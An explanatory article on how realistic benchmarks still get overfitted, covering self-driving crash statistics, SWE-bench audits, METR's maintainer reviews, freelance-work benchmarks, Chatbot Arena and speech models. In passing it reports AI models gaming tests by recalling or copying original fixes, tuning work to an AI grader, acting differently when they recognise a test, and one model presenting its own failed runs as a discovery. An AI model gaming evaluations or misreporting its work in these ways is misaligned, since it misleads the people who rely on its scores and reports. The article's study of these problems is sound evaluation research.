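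| People driving Teslas with active safety features | More than 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |

People manually driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and drowsiness warnings, went 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. That lead could come from the safety features, the drivers, the roads or the mismatched definitions, but not from FSD. Dividing Tesla's figure of nine for FSD by 3.3 gives about 2.7, which would mean that cars on FSD have about 63% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with the same features. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different reports.

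Tesla replies that it has to make some assumptions because its data differ from the government's, and that these could raise or lower the American average. It calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" because Teslas on FSD also do better than Teslas that people drive themselves. Tesla's *Article 39*, a newer set of results, gives more weight to that comparison and separates types of road. It reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, in line with the rough figure above.

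This is a much fairer comparison than the one with all American drivers, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. If they turn it off in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, the hardest miles end up in the manual group, even on the same type of road. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman objects to an earlier version of Tesla's method partly because the drivers, vehicles and locations differed between the groups. Koopman also argues that because Tesla's road types are broad, it could be comparing FSD on motorways with manual driving on rural state roads, which are more dangerous.

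Changes in the mix of roads can also make Tesla look worse. Motorhead reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Koopman quotes Tesla's baseline as one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, the shift would raise the overall collision rate by about 7% even if FSD drove no worse.

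Tesla also reports 793,000 miles of test driving by its engineers in eight European countries, with no collisions due to FSD. An average American driver would have about 1.2 major collisions over that distance, so would have none about 30% of the time. Tesla also decides which collisions count as "due to FSD".

All of these figures describe FSD and an attentive human together. They can help an owner decide whether to use the system, but they provide little evidence about how safe the car would be with nobody watching.

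### What a crash count leaves out

A robotaxi that freezes in front of an ambulance may delay someone's treatment, and a car that passes a stopped school bus puts children at risk. These events usually don't involve a collision, so they don't add to the crash count. The senators' letter cites both problems, along with near misses involving children, and refers to an April 2026 news report that five Waymo cars had blocked emergency workers during a shooting.

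A company could lower its crash count by making its cars stop whenever they are unsure. The cars would probably hit fewer things but block the road more often. Bench2Drive's comfort metric had a similar flaw, since it gave its best scores to cars that spent a lot of time standing still.

Regulators can investigate such behaviour before anyone gets hurt. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The review covers about 1,000 cars and lists no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA hasn't yet decided whether to grant the petition.

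California's new rules cover some of this missing behaviour. Police officers can now send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech reports that the company must respond within 72 hours. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and must direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. A near miss that involves no hard braking or traffic offence could still go unrecorded.

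### Why it is harder than gaming a benchmark

When a developer tunes a model on test items, usually nobody outside the company sees it, but a crash tends to leave witnesses, vehicle damage and sometimes injured people. Cruise couldn't keep the dragging secret because journalists, police and several agencies were all investigating the same crash. Teoh and colleagues assumed that no fatal driverless crash had gone unreported during their study, because the press would almost certainly have noticed one.

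Insurance records, such as those in Waymo's study with Swiss Re, provide another check. They are harder for a company to control than its own reports because an injured person can file a claim regardless of what the company reports. Courts can also punish false reports. Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company owned by General Motors, but losing its permit stopped its commercial service in California. Few developers risk comparable consequences by overfitting a benchmark.

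These checks work best for serious crashes on public streets. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety driver waited too long to take over, or how many quiet miles a fleet drove at night. Lin and colleagues point out that the company usually has both the most complete data and an interest in the result. They propose that before interpreting the data, evaluators state their claim, which events they count, how much driving those events come from, and whom they are comparing. Teoh and colleagues recommend a national requirement to report mileage by month and location, which would make it much harder to hide a change in where the cars drive.

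Misleading comparisons are harder to police than false reports. The senators complain that a company can follow every federal crash-reporting rule and still publish misleading safety statistics, because NHTSA doesn't require independent checks of them. They also cite a California judge's 2025 ruling that Tesla had marketed its Autopilot system deceptively, so companies do face some legal risk when they exaggerate.

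## Do realistic tasks give a truer picture of language models and coding agents?

Tests of language models have become more realistic in the past few years, much as tests of self-driving systems have. Programming is the best-documented case. Early coding tests were short puzzles, such as writing a function that returns the longest word in a sentence, and a program checked the function's output on a few inputs. Contest problems from Codeforces are harder puzzles of the same type.

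Puzzles are easy to score, but most programmers spend their days changing large bodies of code that other people wrote. Researchers therefore began testing models on fixes from real software projects, then added the judgments of those projects' maintainers, and later turned to paid commissions and office work. Scores have often been much lower on the more realistic tests. Overfitting to the less realistic tests could explain some or all of the gap, but so could harder tasks or stricter graders.

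### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone can report a problem with such a project by posting an issue. Someone then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, and submits it for review. The patch usually comes with tests, short programs that run the code and check that it works correctly. If the project's maintainers approve the patch, they merge it into the official code.

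Each SWE-bench task starts with the code as it was just before one of these fixes. An agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands, gets this code and the issue text but not the tests. Afterwards, the scoring program runs two sets of tests on the edited code. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the problem is gone. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

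The code and the problems are real, but nobody reads the agent's code to score it, whereas projects read a fix before deciding whether to accept it.

### Why OpenAI released it and then retired it

In August 2024 the best agents solved only 20% of the original SWE-bench, partly because some tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden tests required the function to give a warning with exact wording whenever anyone used that setting. But the issue didn't mention a warning, and the developers had agreed on the wording in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

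OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, which is one of the risks it monitors, so it was worried about scores that were too low. It worked with 93 developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, most often because the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

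GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the increase came from easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of the remaining fixes would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, but had risen by only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults.

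In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from the code-checking tool pylint required a function called "get_annotation". The issue didn't mention that name, so an agent that fixed the problem but used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library sympy came from a patch that fixed three issues. Agents saw only one of the issues, often fixed it correctly, and then failed the tests for the other two.

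The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated the flawed share at 5 to 10%. If all 82 were impossible, an agent that solved every other task would score about 84%, so better programming could raise the leading agents' scores only slightly.

Models could still score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI warned when it released the benchmark that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 later solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

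To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect "how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" in training. The audit showed that models had seen some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added to their scores. The faulty tests and the contamination make each other worse, because when a test demands a function name that nobody could work out from the issue, an agent that remembers the human fix has a large advantage. A model that solved all 31 nearly impossible tasks in one run would gain about six points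 from those tasks alone, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

### What happened to its successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026, OpenAI had audited this benchmark too and withdrawn its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of five engineers per task found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one user's audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken" because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. In OpenAI's audit, engineers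 judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

These figures imply that the leading models earned some of their points on broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, a model that solves only the other 531 can score at most 72.6%. A model that scores 80.3% has solved 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those must be broken, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. The model might have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed what the tests required, or because it knew the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

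OpenAI traces the faults in both benchmarks to their source material. People write issues for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular patch, not every patch that would work. Using real issues and tests made the tasks more realistic but the scoring poor. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, drawing less on existing material from the internet.

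### What maintainers would accept

A fix that passes every test can still be too messy to merge, or wrong in a way that the tests don't cover. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025.

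The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to review each patch as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly told the agents to write any.

Maintainers can be strict about human-written patches too, and two maintainers may disagree about the same patch. METR therefore had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

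On average, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test score, or 24 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By this calculation, maintainers who treated the agents' patches as they treated human work would still have rejected a little over 40% of those that passed. METR puts the share at roughly half.

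The adjustment relies on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the lower figure and 30 at the higher one.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many failures became less serious, because patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were just badly written. Measuring only whether a patch would be merged misses that progress.

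Both scores describe the same patches for the same tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the difference between them. After METR adjusts for how strictly maintainers judge human work, the remaining difference is mostly a construct gap, meaning that the tests measure only part of what makes a patch acceptable.

That gap may not be overfitting, which would require it to grow as developers tuned their models. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gap is growing.

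The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality, and it does not claim that agents cannot pass review. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally run on new code, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. Newer models could do better than the five in the study.

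One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. With only 27 tasks in METR's sample, the true share of such tasks could also be as high as 19%.

### Paid work outside programming

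OpenAI has also built a benchmark from the work of other professions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts in each occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

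In the first GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The newest models are harder to compare on this benchmark. For example, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, a price and a finished product. The median project took a professional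 about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Human graders compare the agent's work with what the client's freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the graders judge the agent's work at least as good. The first results were very low. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* lists 2.5% for the agent Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Those percentages represent six, five and four projects, so the order of the three agents meant almost nothing.

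GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other, and both used tasks from real jobs, yet the best score was nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which often require agents to operate specialist software and deliver a 3D model or an edited video. The models of 2025 were bad at this. A lawyer deciding whether to use a model would learn little from that score.

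In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models to become more useful as their scores on both benchmarks rise. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could do a whole job. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants.

Scores on freelance projects have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, public by July 2026, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

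Better tools account for part of the increase. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first one revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. METR's agents could not revise their work this way. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

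### When a cheaper grader replaces people

Paying people to inspect 3D models and videos is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The researchers set the judge's threshold so that its average for four earlier models matched the human graders'. They then tried it on two newer models.

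| Models | Automation rate, human graders | Automation rate, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores for the newer ones were two to three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and Center for AI Safety researchers say that AI judges, like the agents they grade, are bad at using such software.

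The critic may also have raised the automated score more than the human one. The newer agents revised their work until this second AI system approved it, and the critic probably missed some of the same flaws as the judge. If so, the agents were in effect tuning each piece of work to an AI grader. Running the judge on work from the same models without the critic would test this.

### Testing models on one organisation's own work

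Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 study in which Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric, a list of requirements that Epoch's employees would also have to meet.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts anything under 100% as a failure, because a person would still have to find and correct the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this.

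*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

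The finding that no model met the standard on any task depends partly on which tasks Epoch included. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the remaining tasks. A measure of how much of Epoch's work AI can do would need to include the removed task.

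### What could explain a 17-point difference?

The difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may be because GPT-6.2 Astra is more overfitted to benchmarks. But two models can also tie on an index because they are good at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found different strengths in the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, helped by a record score in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's work includes plenty of coding and data analysis, and probably not as much advanced mathematics, so different strengths could also explain the difference there.

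Another benchmark of professional work puts the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but also found it bad at software engineering. If Astra's benchmark scores were simply inflated, it should have done worse than Fable 5.2 on both kinds of realistic work.

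The number of tasks also matters. On a set of 11, a model that scored 47 points lower on four tasks and the same on the other seven would average 17 points lower. The gap could therefore come from a few kinds of work, and a different organisation might find a smaller gap or none.

Changes over time are more suggestive of overfitting. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet OpenAI's model averaged 65% on Epoch's work in both rounds. Overfitting would raise a model's benchmark score without improving its performance on real work, but the same pattern would appear if OpenAI had improved its model mainly at things Epoch's staff rarely do.

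### How to tell overfitting from a harder test

Stricter grading is the easiest explanation to check, because evaluators can have a different grader review the same work and put human work through the same review. Without the 47 human patches, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points, nearly a third of which came from maintainers being strict or inconsistent with everyone.

To check whether one benchmark's tasks are harder than another's, evaluators need a measure of difficulty that applies to both. OpenAI used engineers' time estimates when it compared SWE-bench Verified with the original. That wouldn't work for the Remote Labor Index, where Center for AI Safety researchers found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but easily did some that take people hours. A better check is to have the same professionals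 attempt tasks from both benchmarks under the same rules. If their scores fall as much as the models' do, the second benchmark is probably just harder.

An agent's score can depend heavily on its tools and settings. In 2024, GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software around it. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 99.9% with another. Both differences are larger than the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a comparison between two benchmarks is weak evidence of overfitting unless the set-up is equally good on both.

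Overfitting can lower a model's score on a new benchmark only if its developers saw the first one, but a harder task or a stricter grader can lower other models' scores too. The best evidence of overfitting therefore comes from new tasks of the same kind with the same grader. GPT-4, for example, failed every easy Codeforces problem from after a certain date. For coding agents, researchers could collect issues that people posted after a model's training ended, screen the tests for faults, and compare the model's score with its score on older issues of similar difficulty. The two scores would be about the same if the model had learned to repair software, but the score on new issues would be lower if it had memorised old patches.

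## Why are some realistic benchmarks still overfitted, and what protects them?

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The questions come from real users and new ones arrive every day, so nobody can memorise the test in advance. Developers have still tuned models to it. In April 2025, the site's operators announced that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced by the software developer Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version of Llama 4 to the site.

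The site, now called Arena, turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength π and assumes that

chance that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The published scores are these strengths on a more convenient scale. A lead of 100 points means that users prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

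*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study found that some companies tested many versions of a model under false names and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. No academic laboratory tested any private models in that period.

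Access to data was also unequal. A company that runs its own model receives every question users put to it, so it collects more questions if it enters more variants or if its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a Llama model of similar size was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mix, and 49.9% at 70%. The study's most quoted figure, a gain of 112%, is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. The absolute increase was 26 points, which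 put the Cohere model about even with the Llama model.

Meanwhile, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, but it is fairly weak evidence, because practice at answering users' questions could make a model more helpful without teaching it more facts.

The operators disputed much of this. Arena replied that the 112% came from ArenaHard, a static test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters, so it didn't show what would happen on the live site. ArenaHard results have correlated at 98.6% with Arena's human rankings, but that correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. Arena also wrote that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that open models received 40.9% of the data. The disagreement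 over open models' share is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Arena estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that new votes would then gradually eliminate the gain.

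However, Arena's figure covers only luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap. More votes would bring the two scores together. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Those margins overlap too, but if the higher-scoring version suits Arena's voters better, it would keep its lead even with more votes.

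Arena regards that kind of lead as real improvement, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want. But its users are disproportionately software developers, the site limits questions to 12,000 characters, and a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. People may also vote for an answer because it is friendly or confident, without checking whether it is right. So even though every vote comes from a real person, choosing the variant that wins the most votes can widen both the distribution gap and the construct gap.

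Some of the questions also repeat from month to month. In the data that Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company with a large sample of one month's questions has already seen some of the next month's.

### Speech models that reproduce a benchmark's mistakes

Developers test speech-recognition models on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of speeches from the European Parliament. They score each model by the share of words that differ from a reference transcript. In August 2026, researchers at the voice-AI company Hume AI reported that the models with the best scores were partly reproducing errors in the reference transcripts (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*). They tested 11 models, using cases where someone who only heard the recording would have no reason to write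 what the reference says.

They looked for such cases in three ways:

- **Errors in the reference.** Speakers often open with "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you". The researchers found 1,113 likely errors by looking for places where four of the 11 models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. They scored each of those four on errors that the other three had flagged.
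- **Silenced numbers.** They erased a number from the recording and checked whether the model still wrote the right one.
- **Spelling.** VoxPopuli writes "Mr" and another benchmark, LibriSpeech, writes "Mister". A model that switches between them to match is responding to something other than the word's sound.

The six models with word error rates of 5.4 to 5.8% on VoxPopuli reproduced between 18% and 30% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. The other five had error rates of at least 6.5% and reproduced no more than 10%. Six of the 11 models also switched between "Mr" and "Mister" to match the benchmark more often than chance would explain.

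The likely errors affect roughly 3% of the words in the reference. On average, the leading six reproduced 22% of these errors and the rest 5%, which would lower the leaders' error rates by about half a percentage point relative to the rest. That is a large part of the 0.7-point gap between the two groups.

The models could recognize the words they left out. On full recordings, the six leading models almost never transcribed the opening "Thank you". When the researchers cut the recordings down to just those words, the same models transcribed them between 67% and 100% of the time. Something in the rest of the recording prompted the models to follow the benchmark's conventions.

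To find out what it was, Lebryk and colleagues then added noise to the old recordings and collected new speeches from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. The table shows how often the six leading models reproduced errors.

| Model | Original recordings | Original recordings with added noise | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30% | 29% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 3% | 15% |
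| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 7% | 17% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | little change | 12% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19% | little change | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 4% | 12% |

Noise nearly removed the behaviour in three models and left it intact in the other three. Adding noise makes a recording sound more like everyday audio, but it doesn't change the speaker or the words. The speaker's voice seems to be one of the cues, because computer-generated speech in the voices of VoxPopuli's test speakers also triggered the behaviour, while a generic voice reading the same words had less effect on many models. Building a "realistic" benchmark by adding noise to old recordings could therefore carry over the old overfitting.

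The gap between the two groups mostly closed on new recordings. The leading six reproduced about 15% of the errors in the new transcripts, compared with 11% for the other five. The new transcripts contain different errors, so only the comparison between groups is informative. Phi-4 is an exception, since its rate didn't fall.

The cause is still unclear. In a widely used copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models reproduced errors no more often for those speakers than for the others. Lebryk and colleagues suggest that the cause could be memorised data or the way developers select models, and that finding out would require developers to disclose more about their training data.

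### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a broader form of this problem. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, so its test results may not predict what it does for users. A coding agent might notice that a supposed company's files are oddly tidy and its customers' names obviously invented, and take more care than it would on a real job. As the speech models show, a model can react to signs of a benchmark without understanding what a test is. When Lebryk and colleagues attached eight seconds of VoxPopuli audio to clips in new speakers' synthetic voices, five of the leading six models reproduced 4 to 10 percentage points more errors than they did after eight seconds of other speech. Researchers could test language models similarly by keeping a task fixed and changing only the signs that it is a test. Keeping the test secret wouldn't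 help, because an unfamiliar test can still look like a test. More realistic files and requests can make a test harder to tell from real use, although a single overlooked clue may still reveal it.

### Secret and fresh items

Secret items prevent a model from memorising the answers, as some models did with SWE-bench Verified. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny language model on the public test items for nine of the ten tasks in HELM-lite, a popular set of language-model tests. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, above the 80.9% of the leader at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 6.8% on the task they had left out. The researchers cheated deliberately, so their result shows that a model can get a top score by memorising a public test, but it is little evidence of how often developers do this.

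Test questions are hard to keep secret when evaluating commercial models, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers. A secret set is safest when evaluators use it rarely and replace it often. But replacing the items doesn't fix faults in the procedure that produces them. The Parliament's June 2026 transcripts still leave out "Thank you", so a model that had learned to omit those words everywhere would score higher on the new recordings too.

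### Limits on submissions

Limiting submissions reduces how much luck inflates the best score. If all the variants are equally good, luck raises the best score by an average of about 2.0 standard errors with 27 variants and 0.85 with three. Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanently publishing every score.

Arena chose to correct for the luck afterwards, using fresh votes. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 marked the model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes after release. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately, but it treats the score of any model that was tested anonymously as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. If a model enters shortly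 before its public release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

Fresh votes remove luck from Arena scores, but the scores still favor whatever suits Arena's voters. Statistical corrections have the same limit. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose adjusting scores across a leaderboard to account for selection and publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model. This would discourage readers from treating a two-point lead as meaningful.

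### Giving every model the same practice

ImageNet came with a training set, so the models researchers compared had usually been trained on the same images. Most language-model benchmarks provide only the test, and developers decide how much to prepare their models for it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this preparation "training on the test task". The model never sees the test items, so this isn't cheating, but a weaker model can outscore a stronger one if it has trained more for the task.

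One remedy is for the evaluator to train every model on the same practice examples before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks had apparently come from uneven preparation.

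Equal practice also changes what developers gain by tuning. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe a leaderboard as a game in which each developer decides how much to spend on tuning to the benchmark. A developer in place r has no reason to tune if

cost of overtaking the model above ≥ reward for place r − 1 minus reward for place r

Suppose a higher place on the leaderboard is worth $1 million in sales and overtaking costs $200,000. The lower-ranked developer will tune its model to the benchmark, and its rival then has a reason to respond. Chen and colleagues prove that if even one developer would profit from overtaking the one ranked just above it, there is no stable outcome in which every developer is content with its own spending.

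Practice makes overtaking require more training because each further gain takes more training than the last. In the curve that Chen and colleagues fit to their experiments, a model's score, after a transformation, rises with log(1 + e), where e is the number of training steps. On this curve, a model that has already trained for 3,000 steps would need about 54,000 more to improve as much as it did in its first 18.

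Chen and colleagues estimated how many extra training steps a Qwen2.5 model would need to overtake a better one of a different size on Winogrande, which tests whether models can tell what a pronoun refers to. When the models had not first had equal practice, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had practiced for 3,000 steps, it would take at least 384,668 extra steps, partly because the better models had improved too. Nobody trained a model for that long, so the estimate relies on extending fitted curves far beyond the data. It also covers only one benchmark and one family of models, so the exact number means little.

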